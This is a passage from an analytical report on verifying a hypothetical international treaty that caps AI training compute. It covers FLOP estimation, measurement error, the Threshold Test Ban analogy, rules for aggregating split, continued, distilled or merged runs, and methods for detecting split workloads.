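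*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) is the closest study of the words "sole purpose". Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes that a model with any second purpose loses the exemption. The Act also separates scientific research from research that aims at a product, without defining either. For definitions, Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes the same distinction and limits scientific research to experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year. Scale and purpose could then both serve as tests for AI. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research, while work on using chips more efficiently would count as product development.

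Pistillo sees problems with both tests. Some of the purest science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and a general discovery about learning may end up in next year's product, whatever its discoverers intended.

A's four runs would raise the same problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so each of A's runs would cost roughly $400,000, which a large laboratory could afford. A has a good case on scale, but it might lose the exemption on grounds of purpose because of a single message in which an official proposed licensing one of the models to a drug company.

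The companies and the Commission do not appear to dispute that the agents broke into outside systems, but months later lawyers still disagree about whether the law applies. A tribunal interpreting a similar exemption in a training treaty could face this argument as well as the dispute over what A did.

### When the limit changes during a dispute

A fixed compute limit becomes less protective as algorithms improve, so the MIRI draft makes the limit easy to change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention take much longer. Its members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to the lists of controlled chemicals, and the additions took effect in June 2020, after a 180-day waiting period.

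A fast procedure raises the question of which limit applies to a run that has already happened or is still in progress. The usual answer comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. Under Article 13, a state breaches an obligation only if it was bound by that obligation when it acted, so a new limit cannot make illegal a run that finished before the limit took effect.

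Suppose A did its four runs back to back over 48 days, and on day 20 the Director-General lowered the limit from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP. The first run had ended on day 12, so it remained lawful. The third and fourth runs began after the change and used 4×10^23 FLOP each, so both were illegal. B could prove this from A's declaration without showing any link between the runs.

The second run is harder to judge. It had used about 2.7×10^23 FLOP by day 20 and passed the new limit a day later. Under Article 14 of the same Articles, continuing conduct is a breach for as long as it conflicts with an obligation. A would therefore be in breach from day 21 if operations from before the change count towards the total. If they don't, A used only 1.3×10^23 FLOP under the new rule and did not breach it. The draft doesn't say whether they count. It could settle this in one sentence, or give developers a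 short period in which to stop.

If the Council let the lower limit lapse on day 50, the third and fourth runs would remain breaches, because the limit was in force when A carried them out. Likewise, if the Council doubled the ceiling to 2×10^24 FLOP after B complained, a single run of 1.6×10^24 FLOP that A had already carried out would remain a breach. But the Council would probably not punish A severely for a run of a size it had just declared acceptable.

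The Director-General's emergency power also has a gap, because it covers the thresholds but not the definition of a training run, which the Director-General can only propose to change. Suppose the original definition did not treat a chain of linked runs as one, and the Council amended it on day 20 to do so. In its commentary on Article 15, which deals with breaches made up of several acts, the International Law Commission advises courts to count only the acts that follow the new obligation. A used about 9.3×10^23 FLOP from day 20 to day 48, so it would be just under the limit even if B proved every link.

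## Measuring the compute of one training run

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run from either the chips used or the model produced. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe both methods and stress that each gives only an approximation, because details such as driver software change the number of operations a chip performs.

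### Two formulas

The hardware-based formula starts from the chips:

C = N × H × L × U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- L is the length of the run in seconds.
- U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved.

This is the calculation behind A's declared totals. It gives 4.1×10^23 FLOP for each run, which the example rounds to 4×10^23.

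Outsiders might be able to check the number of chips and the dates. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, although Nvidia also advertises a figure for the H100 that is twice as high and applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. Only A supplies the utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would put one of A's runs between 2.1×10^23 and 6.2×10^23 FLOP. Four linked runs exceed the limit only if utilisation was above 24%, and three only if above 32%. A has conceded 40% in its declaration, a figure that B could hardly have proved.

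The parameter-based formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given piece of data. D is the number of tokens, or pieces of data, that the model processes in training. A token may be a short word in a text or one amino acid in a protein. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per active parameter per token.

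Suppose A's first model has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and processed a trillion amino acids:

6 × 70×10^9 parameters × 10^12 tokens = 4.2×10^23 FLOP

We chose these numbers to match the hardware estimate, but the formula also works well on real language models. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the simple formula. A detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for long texts gives 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%.

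The formula is less reliable for some scientific models. An image model may reuse the same parameters on different parts of a picture, so its computation depends on the size of the picture as well as the number of parameters. If one of A's models forecasts the weather from global maps, six operations per parameter could be far too few.

The two methods also need different evidence. The parameter-based formula requires the model's design and the amount of training data. Developers often keep these secret, but they can use the formula before training starts. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulators because it is simple and reveals less. They would still make developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them.

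### How far apart the two estimates can be

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 estimates for models whose developers had published enough information. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work that found a difference of at most a factor of 2, but this is probably not a firm limit, because the standard deviation in their own data was 0.68, which puts a model one standard deviation above the average slightly over 2.

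They propose treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the reporting rules. A state could exceed the compute limit and still stay well under that threshold. Suppose it trains a model with 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and reports 9×10^23. If B's estimate from the chips is correct, it will be about 4.4 times the reported figure. That gap is larger than honest methods usually produce, but the state can blame B's assumptions, and a tribunal that waited for a tenfold gap would clear the state.

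The tenfold figure suits the EU law that Erben and colleagues were writing for. Passing its threshold of 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties, and an error of a factor of 2 seldom matters much. Under a prohibition, a tribunal could instead make the state explain the gap. If B assumed 40% utilisation, a 4.4-fold gap would mean that the chips ran at about 9%, less than half the bottom of the usual range, and the state would have to show what had slowed them down.

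An honest developer could also fail the tenfold test. One worked example in the European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters. Its training took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which comes to 6.5×10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. The description fits Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta says it trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The parameter-based formula gives that model about 6.6×10^22 FLOP, a tenth as much. The reported chip hours and token count could still both be correct. Meta used the outputs of larger models in the training, and running those models may have taken chip time that the formula leaves out. The chips may also have run well below 50% utilisation.

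Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the two estimates cannot expose a state that falsifies both so that they agree. They suggest that a regulator make a third estimate from energy use. B has electricity data, but these show how long the chips were busy much better than how efficiently they worked.

If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit, the tribunal needs a rule for combining them, which the treaty would have to specify. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. Suppose three linked runs come to 1.3×10^24 FLOP when estimated from hardware and 0.8×10^24 when estimated from parameters. The geometric mean is 1.02×10^24, which is over the limit, and the harmonic mean is 0.99×10^24, which is under it.

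### What else changes the count

**Number format.** Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. If A used 8 bits at the same utilisation, each run used about 8×10^23 FLOP, and B would need to link only two runs. A could halve its apparent total by declaring 16 bits when it used 8. The parameter-based estimate would then be twice the hardware-based one, but a gap of that size can also arise without a false declaration.

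The rules for counting differ too. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their equivalent in the 16-bit format FP16, whichever is higher. They give no conversion rate, but they weight chip capacity by the number of bits, which suggests that one 32-bit operation counts as two. A run of 6×10^23 operations in 32 bits would then be 1.2×10^24 FLOP under their MIRI draft, and illegal, but only 6×10^23 by the Commission's method. Erben and colleagues favour equal counting because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats differ only marginally in ability.

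**Sparse models.** Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If A's protein model had 280 billion parameters but used only 70 billion for each token, the correct estimate would still be 4.2×10^23 FLOP. An expert who counted all 280 billion parameters would get 1.7×10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that a single run had broken the limit.

A finer kind of sparsity sets individual parameters to zero. Erben and colleagues exclude operations on those zeros from the compute count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count them if the hardware performs them. They argue that developers will exploit any narrow definition by moving work into whatever category it exempts.

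**Repeated data.** D must include every pass over the data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. The correct total is about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. A developer that counted the data only once would get less than 10^21 FLOP, and the MIRI draft would not require it to report a run of that size.

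**Recomputed work.** To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. At most, this adds two operations per parameter and token, so the 6 in the formula becomes 8 and A's run grows to 5.6×10^23 FLOP. Two such runs would together exceed the limit. The Commission excludes recomputation, while Casper and colleagues want to include it. A's utilisation figure of 40% is therefore ambiguous until A says whether it counted recomputation.

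Chip failures matter less, because after a crash a run repeats only the steps since its last checkpoint. Erben and colleagues estimate that failures about every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only 1%. Abandoned experiments can use much more computation, but whether to include them in the total is a question about adding up separate runs.

**Shared chips.** A might say that it was also using its chips to answer users' questions with finished models, which is not training. If that made up a third of the work, each run's training compute falls to about 2.7×10^23 FLOP, and three linked runs become legal. A chip's utilisation figures do not separate jobs running at the same time. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is probably rare in the training of advanced models, so a tribunal could reasonably ask A for records of the other jobs.

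### When the range of error crosses the limit

The table shows the compute figures the judges would have to assess if B proved that two, three or four runs belonged together. They are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is 1.

| Linked runs | Best estimate | Range with a 30% error | Range with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.8 | 0.56 to 1.04 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Three | 1.2 | 0.84 to 1.56 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
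| Four | 1.6 | 1.12 to 2.08 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

If the compute estimate has a 30% error, four linked runs are illegal at every value in that range, but if it could be off by a factor of 2, they could be legal even if A admitted that all four were linked.

A tribunal can still decide the case when the range crosses the limit. Suppose the experts agree that the true total has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the best estimate, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the total exceeds the limit is then about 91% for four runs and 70% for three. Either way, B would meet the civil standard of proof but not the criminal one.

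B must also prove that the runs are linked. If the judges are 70% sure that three runs belong together and 70% sure that their combined compute exceeds the limit, the chance that both are true is 49%, assuming the two questions are independent. Courts usually ask whether each fact is proved and don't multiply the probabilities, so B could win even though its claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. A treaty could avoid this by setting a standard of proof for the breach as a whole.

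The size of the error in a sum depends on whether the individual errors are independent. Suppose the typical error for each run is 30%, or 1.2×10^23 FLOP. If the errors at the four sites have nothing to do with one another, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. The typical error of the total then grows with the square root of the number of runs:

1.2×10^23 × √4 = 2.4×10^23 FLOP, or 15% of the total

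If the error is the same at all four sites, the total is off by 4 × 1.2×10^23 = 4.8×10^23 FLOP, which is still 30%. Independent errors could come from a badly recorded start time at one site or a few broken chips at another. The larger errors are probably shared, because A is likely to have used the same software to measure utilisation and the same number format in all four runs. Deliberate under-reporting would also push every figure in the same direction.

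### What a margin in the treaty would do

The European Commission lets developers choose how they estimate compute, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. The 30% tolerance applies to the accuracy of the reported figure and does not raise the threshold.

A training treaty could put a margin above or below its limit. With a margin above, a breach might begin at an estimate of 1.3×10^24 FLOP, and B would have to link all four runs because three total only 1.2×10^24. Few states would be punished because of a measurement error, but developers would soon treat 1.3×10^24 as the real limit. With a margin below, a developer would have to keep its estimate under about 7.7×10^23, so that the true figure would be within the limit even if it was 30% higher. Two linked runs would then be enough to break the rule.

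Drafters could also remove the largest unknown by fixing utilisation at 50% for everyone. The tribunal would then need only the type of chip, the number of chips and the time they spent on the run. Each of A's runs would count as 5.2×10^23 FLOP, and any two together would pass the limit. The rule would overstate the computation of developers below 50% utilisation and let those above it do some extra training. But judges would not have to settle an argument over utilisation, which only A can measure.

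### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in support of numerical caps. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did prevent disputes over wording, but there was still a long argument over how to measure the size of Soviet tests.

American seismologists estimated the yield, or explosive power, of a Soviet test from the waves that it sent through the Earth. The relation was roughly:

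magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock beneath the test site. The Americans knew it best for their own site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better. A typical estimate is that this raises the magnitude by 0.35, which would make a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 440 kilotons on the Nevada scale.

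Every estimate made with the Nevada scale shared this error, so measuring more tests could not remove it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a yield of 320 to 640 kilotons for a test on 14 September 1980, a range entirely above the limit. If that estimate used the Nevada scale without a correction, the corrected range would be about 110 to 220 kilotons, which includes the limit.

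*Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but could lead to consultations. This understanding allowed for the difficulty of predicting how powerful a bomb would be. It did not set a margin of error for the other side's measurements or specify how large a "slight" breach could be. An AI developer would have a weaker excuse for exceeding a compute limit, because it can track the total during a run and stop before reaching the limit.

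The accusations continued through the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Soviets had violated the treaty, and Reagan's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987) repeated his administration's earlier finding of a likely violation. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, replied that the accusations had always been false and that proper methods for estimating Soviet yields had been published before the treaty was negotiated. Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for the US Congress, found in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance, given their uncertainty.

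The same analysts explained why better seismology might not be enough. The certainty a state demands depends on how much it values the treaty and how likely it thinks the other side is to cheat, so two officials could accept the same range of yields and still disagree about whether the treaty was verifiable.

No court ever ruled on the tests, but the two governments made progress by measuring explosions together. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists could calculate the yield from the wave's speed without relying on distant seismic stations. Seismologists could then calibrate their scale against the result. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols in June 1990, 16 years after the treaty.

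A tribunal could calibrate A's figures in a similar way. Experts for both states could watch A's chips repeat a few hundred steps of each run, time the steps, and calculate the utilisation. Unlike a nuclear explosion, part of a training run can be repeated, provided A still has the code, the data and a checkpoint to start from. The measured utilisation would replace A's figure of 40%, but it would be of little use if A supplied different code from what it originally used.

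## When several training runs count as one

B loses if the tribunal treats A's four runs separately, however accurately engineers measure them. B has to show a link between at least three of the runs, and the treaty has to treat runs linked in that way as one. Runs can be linked when several sites split the training of one model, when one run continues another, when a model learns from another model's outputs, or when a developer merges finished models into one. These links leave different evidence, and existing rules add up the compute differently for each.

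### Split training

When sites split the training of one model, they link their runs by regularly exchanging results. Each site trains its own copy of the weights on its own share of the data, and without the exchange the copies would diverge into different models.

B would therefore look for heavy traffic between the sites at regular intervals, which may be visible even if A encrypted it. Checkpoints would be stronger evidence, because two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. If the four sites saved nearly identical weights on the same day, A could hardly claim that it was training four models. B can also check A's own account against the models' design and data, which should differ between, say, a protein model and a weather model.

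The MIRI draft's definition of a training run does not depend on where the chips are, so the legal question here is easy. Four sites working on one set of parameters would count as one run of 1.6×10^24 FLOP, and A would have passed the limit after seven and a half days. Developers can also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives this as the reason the draft now requires states to register more chip clusters.

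### Continued training

Two runs can also be linked by their weights, when the second starts from a checkpoint that the first saved. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk, so B may find no trace of the transfer on any network. The second run's training logs would be better evidence, because they usually record how the model's errors shrink, and a model with random weights makes very poor predictions at first. If the errors in A's second run were small from the first minutes, the run must have started from weights that someone had already trained. Experts could then compare its earliest checkpoint with the last one from the first run.

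If this is the only link that B can prove, the case depends on whether the second run counts as pre-training or post-training. If it is pre-training, the two runs count as one run of 8×10^23 FLOP, which is lawful with approval. If it is post-training, the second run exceeds the 10^23 FLOP limit by itself.

Article II of the draft defines pre-training as training before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation", and post-training as any run after pre-training. If A trained first on all known proteins and then on more of the same data, the second run would be pre-training, but if the second run used only antibodies, it would look like adaptation to a domain. These definitions are hard to apply when a developer changes the mixture of data gradually, as many do towards the end of pre-training. A plan written before the first run could settle whether the second was pre-training. If the plan provided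 for 24 days of training on general data, A would want the judges to see it, even though it would prove B's link.

With three runs in a chain, A can no longer defend them as pre-training, because they total 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which is above the general limit of 10^24. A might instead defend the later runs as post-training. If the judges followed the commentary by Scher and colleagues and applied the post-training limit only to older models, A could argue that each later run faced only the general limit and stayed below it. A developer could then keep extending a new model indefinitely, as long as each run stayed under the general limit.

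The EU closes this gap by counting training compute over a model's whole life. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that life begins with the first large pre-training run. The law firm Freshfields explains that it stays the same model throughout its development and use unless another company significantly modifies it. A developer that trains its own model further never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under this approach, A's chain of four runs would produce one model with 1.6×10^24 FLOP, whatever A called the stages.

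A lifetime total can only rise, which matters more under a prohibition than under the EU's reporting duties. Suppose a hospital uses a model trained with 9×10^23 FLOP and updates it each month with another 10^22 FLOP. The eleventh update would be illegal, even though it is no larger than the previous ten. The hospital would have to start again with a new model.

### Further training by another company

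The EU applies a different rule when someone other than the original developer continues the training. A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of a new model, but its duties cover only the modification. Orrick notes that the one-third figure is an "indicative criterion". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is high so that most companies that adapt a model do not take on a provider's duties.

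If a separate company had carried out A's second run, it would have used as much compute as the first run, three times the amount that makes a company a provider. But the one-third rule decides which company is responsible for a model, and it would be a poor way to limit a model's total training compute. If four companies in turn each increased that compute by 30%, starting from 4×10^23 FLOP, none would cross the one-third threshold, but the total would reach about 1.14×10^24 FLOP.

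The MIRI draft makes each state answerable for every organisation in its jurisdiction, so state A would gain nothing by splitting a training run between two of its own companies. It might gain by splitting the run with another country. State A could publish a model trained with 8×10^23 FLOP, and a company in state C could then train that model with another 8×10^23. The total would be 1.6×10^24 FLOP, but neither state would have hosted more than 10^24. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit a breach is responsible for its help, but state B would first need to show that C had committed a breach and that A knew about C's plans.

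Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original training compute, a lower threshold than one third. They base this on an estimate that fine-tuning starts to improve a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of that compute. They proposed the threshold for an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but a treaty could adopt the same figure. For a model like A's first one, fine-tuning above 6×10^22 FLOP would count.

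Any such exemption will miss some important changes, because a small amount of training can have a noticeable effect. Erben and colleagues describe a training stage that taught Tülu 405B, an open language model, which of two answers people would prefer. This stage took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

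### Distilled training

In distillation, a new model (the student) is trained on data from an existing one (the teacher), and that data is the link between them. Besides written answers, the teacher may supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which engineers call soft labels. To show the link, B would need A's training data or the records of A's requests to the teacher. If the fourth model learned from protein sequences that appear in no public database but that A's first model readily produces, A would have to explain where they came from.

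No clause of the MIRI draft adds the teacher's compute to the student's. Producing outputs does not count as training, and the teacher's own training was a separate run on different parameters. If A's first three models taught the fourth, each of the four runs would count separately as 4×10^23 FLOP, and proving the link would not help B show that A had exceeded the FLOP limits.

The technical body could partly close this gap through its whitelist of approved methods. The draft's definition of development methods includes "data generation", so the body could refuse to approve distillation, or approve it only from small teacher models. Inspectors might also notice a teacher model's output in the training data that developers must submit before a monitored run.

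Proposals for counting distillation differ widely. Erben and colleagues ask whether the teacher's work depends on the particular model being trained. They would exclude text that a teacher wrote and that other developers could reuse, just as they exclude the computation used to make any other data set. They would count the computation for soft labels, but not the teacher's own training. They concede that distillation still needs special consideration. The EU's AI Act is broader on reusable data, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards a model's total computation.

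Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including on training a teacher model. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for V3, but left out the cost of R1, the model it had used as V3's teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust for the compute saved by using a teacher, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten.

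The table applies these rules to A's fourth model, on the assumption that each of the three teachers is as large as the student and that, for soft labels, all three process the student's entire data set. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the three teachers would double the student's total.

| Counting rule | Compute of the fourth model, in FLOP | Above 10^24? |
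|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 4×10^23 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, reusable text | 4×10^23 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, soft labels | 8×10^23 | No |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.6×10^24 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Up to 4×10^24 | Yes, if the saving exceeds 2.5 times |

The saving is the hardest of these figures to prove. Pistillo and Villalobos note that their estimates of it come from experiments not designed to measure it. A tribunal that adopted their rule would have to choose a multiplier for A's model, and the experts for A and B could disagree about whether it was two or three.

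Casper and colleagues propose counting abandoned attempts as well as teachers, since developers often train several versions and keep the best. If A had made four attempts at one protein model, with no weights or data shared between them, they would count all four as one project totaling 1.6×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would exclude the three attempts that A discarded, because they think failed experiments contribute more to general knowledge than to any single model.

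### The distillation accusations of 2026

Recent accusations by American laboratories show what evidence of distillation looks like. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had identified the developers through IP addresses, information from other companies, and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also said that MiniMax had redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

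OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in the same month, in a memo to a US House committee. OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had circumvented its access restrictions. The Chinese government rejected the accusations when the White House raised them in April.

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have gained some knowledge from them indirectly. Other critics replied that American laboratories had also trained on other people's writing without permission. That may be a fair complaint, but it is not evidence about whether the distillation took place.

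Anthropic's evidence, if accurate, shows that someone collected the outputs, but it does not by itself prove that a developer trained a model on them or show how much the model gained. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3. That percentage understates their possible effect, because a small set of well-chosen examples can matter a great deal in post-training.

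B would be in a worse position than Anthropic. Anthropic and the other American laboratories owned the alleged teachers, so they could search their own records for suspicious requests. In the example case, A owns both the teachers and the student, so only A has records of the requests.

### When every model is an heir

DeepSeek's point about web pages applies to almost every new language model. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and Erben and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell whether a data set contains such text or which model produced it. If a treaty counted every teacher's training compute toward a new model's total, a developer that trained on ordinary web pages would have to include the compute of most of the large models in use.

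A rule that added the teacher model's full training compute to the student's would soon produce absurd totals. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5×10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, a model with public weights. Suppose a clinic uses that model to label some medical records, then trains a tiny model on the labels with 10^20 FLOP. The tiny model's total would be about five times the treaty's limit. If a hundred clinics did this, each would have to count the same 5×10^24 FLOP.

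Models can also contribute to each other's training. DeepSeek used an R1 model as a teacher for V3, and built the version of R1 that it released on V3's base model. A rule that added each model's total to the other's would count some of the same training twice.

If nearly every developer were in breach, the states that control enforcement could choose whom to punish. A's lawyers could point to dozens of similar models in B's laboratories, and the tribunal would have no principled reason to condemn only A's models.

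Casper and colleagues avoid most of this by exempting resources that a developer obtains free from others, including open models and data sets. They argue that the origin of such resources is often impossible to trace, and that everyone has access to them. To stop a developer from exempting part of its own project by publishing it first, they suggest still counting anything the developer released within about six months before the new project began. Companies that formally work together would count as one developer.

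The exemption is better suited to a reporting law than to a prohibition. Dozens of open models from before the treaty would be above 10^24 FLOP, and training on their outputs could make new models more capable without adding to the compute count. Exempting these outputs keeps the clinic legal but also allows a state to distil the strongest open model it can find. A compute limit cannot easily separate the two cases, but a whitelist could if it allowed distillation for narrow tasks, such as labelling records, and forbade it for general-purpose models.

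### Merged training

A developer can average the weights of finished models to make a new model with some of the abilities of each. Averaging generally works only for models that descend from the same checkpoint, because networks trained from different random starts store what they have learned in incompatible ways. If A's final model were an average of several others, this would suggest that those models also had a common ancestor. If B claims that A's model is such an average, experts could test this by averaging the checkpoints and comparing the result with A's model.

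Erben and colleagues would count a shared ancestor's training once, then add each branch's later training. Suppose A's first run produced a base model, the other three runs each continued training it on different data, and A averaged the three results. The base contributes 4×10^23 FLOP and the branches 1.2×10^24, for a total of 1.6×10^24. Adding the full history of each branch would give 2.4×10^24, because it would count the base three times.

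They suggest a different rule for a developer that combines finished models into a larger one, in which each piece of data passes through only some of the parts. They would count the compute of the largest part instead of the sum. If A combined its four models in this way, the result would count as 4×10^23 FLOP plus any further training, and would probably be legal. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no sign that developers do so, but a treaty that banned large runs would make the incentive much stronger.

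The MIRI draft does not mention merging. Averaging is simple arithmetic and involves no learning or search, so it is probably not a training run, and it takes almost no computation. B could argue that all four runs optimised the parameters of the final model and so belong to one process. If A trained the merged model further, that would probably be post-training, subject to the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

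### Clauses against splitting

None of the MIRI draft's 15 articles contains a general rule for adding runs together. The definition of a training run comes closest, because it includes large searches for the best settings, in which a developer trains many versions of a model and compares them. B could argue that the definition was therefore meant to count related attempts as one run. The definition also includes curriculum training, in which a model moves through planned stages, and that would support B if each of A's runs continued from the previous one.

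Under Article V of the draft, states may not break up or reassign clusters of chips to avoid registering them, or move small clusters between sites to defeat monitoring. A's lawyers could argue that because the drafters forbade splitting in the article on chips but not in the article on training, the omission may have been deliberate. B could answer that international law requires judges to read a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose, and that a limit on training means little if a developer can divide any large run into four.

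Article VIII restricts research on "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That comes close to an anti-circumvention clause, but it covers developing such methods, not using them. A could have passed weights from site to site by ordinary means without doing any research.

Other areas of law offer two models for a better clause. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a payment into smaller ones to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. Under a similar rule, B would have to prove why A divided its training, probably using A's internal messages. EU merger law can treat several transactions between the same two companies within two years as a single merger, regardless of motive. A training treaty could similarly add up all runs by one developer within a year, but a university that trained four unrelated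 models would then be in breach.

A treaty could also define the total by descent, counting once each operation that helped produce the final weights or any weights they descend from. In the example case, split, continued and merged training would all come to 1.6×10^24 FLOP, while four unrelated models would be counted separately. Distillation would need its own rule, since a student's weights do not descend from its teacher's. Models older than the treaty would also need one, and the draft already has a post-training limit for them.

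### Separate acts that form one breach

General international law also recognises that lawful acts can add up to a breach. Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers breaches through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The International Law Commission's examples include genocide, apartheid and systematic racial discrimination. A single discriminatory decision may breach some other rule, but a state breaches a ban on systematic discrimination only when its decisions form a system.

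The Commission cites a 1978 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on British treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland to explain what must connect the acts. The court looked for incidents that were "sufficiently numerous and inter-connected" to amount to a pattern or system. B would therefore have to show that the runs were connected, for example by shared weights or a common plan, and not just that they were similar and took place in the same month. Similarly, missile tests that are each lawful may together reveal a forbidden missile.

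Article 15 gives B limited help because it applies only if the treaty itself defines the series as wrongful. According to the Commission, the treaty's wording also determines how many acts, and of what type, make up the series. The MIRI draft prohibits any single run above the limit, so A could argue that four smaller runs, even connected ones, are outside Article 15. If the treaty included a descent rule, Article 15 would apply.

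Article 15 would then fix the date of the breach. If A trained the four runs back to back, the total passed 10^24 FLOP on day 30, halfway through the third run. A was not in breach before that day, but from then on the breach covers the whole series from the first day, including two runs that were lawful when they finished. A state that stopped on day 29 would have committed no breach, even if it had planned to continue.

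### Detecting split workloads

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers how a regulator could notice that a developer had divided a large run. The paper assumes that the developer rents its chips from cloud companies and wants its model within about 18 months. It also assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, and that these companies check their customers' identities, record how the chips are used without looking at code or data, and share reports on large jobs.

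The method first compares each job's total computation, speed and traffic between machines with set thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The method then combines a customer's suspicious jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange enough data. If their total computation or combined speed is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

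The screening threshold has to be far below the legal limit to catch the pieces of a divided run. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs from 10^24. The same ratio would put the screening threshold under the MIRI draft at 10^22 FLOP, which is also where the draft's monitoring begins.

Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would catch runs divided into successive jobs, runs divided between sites, and training disguised as other work, because dividing a run does not reduce its total computation and a disguise can only add activity. They identify one case in which the method would fail, where sites could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Researchers have tried this kind of training only at a small scale, but if it improved, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips that can attest to their own work.

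All these results come from reasoning, not from experiments. Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real or simulated jobs, so nobody knows how often it would flag innocent customers. They accept many false alarms because they consider a missed run far worse. Their assumptions also fit companies better than states. A customer cannot easily alter its cloud provider's records, but state A may own the data centres or control the companies that run them.

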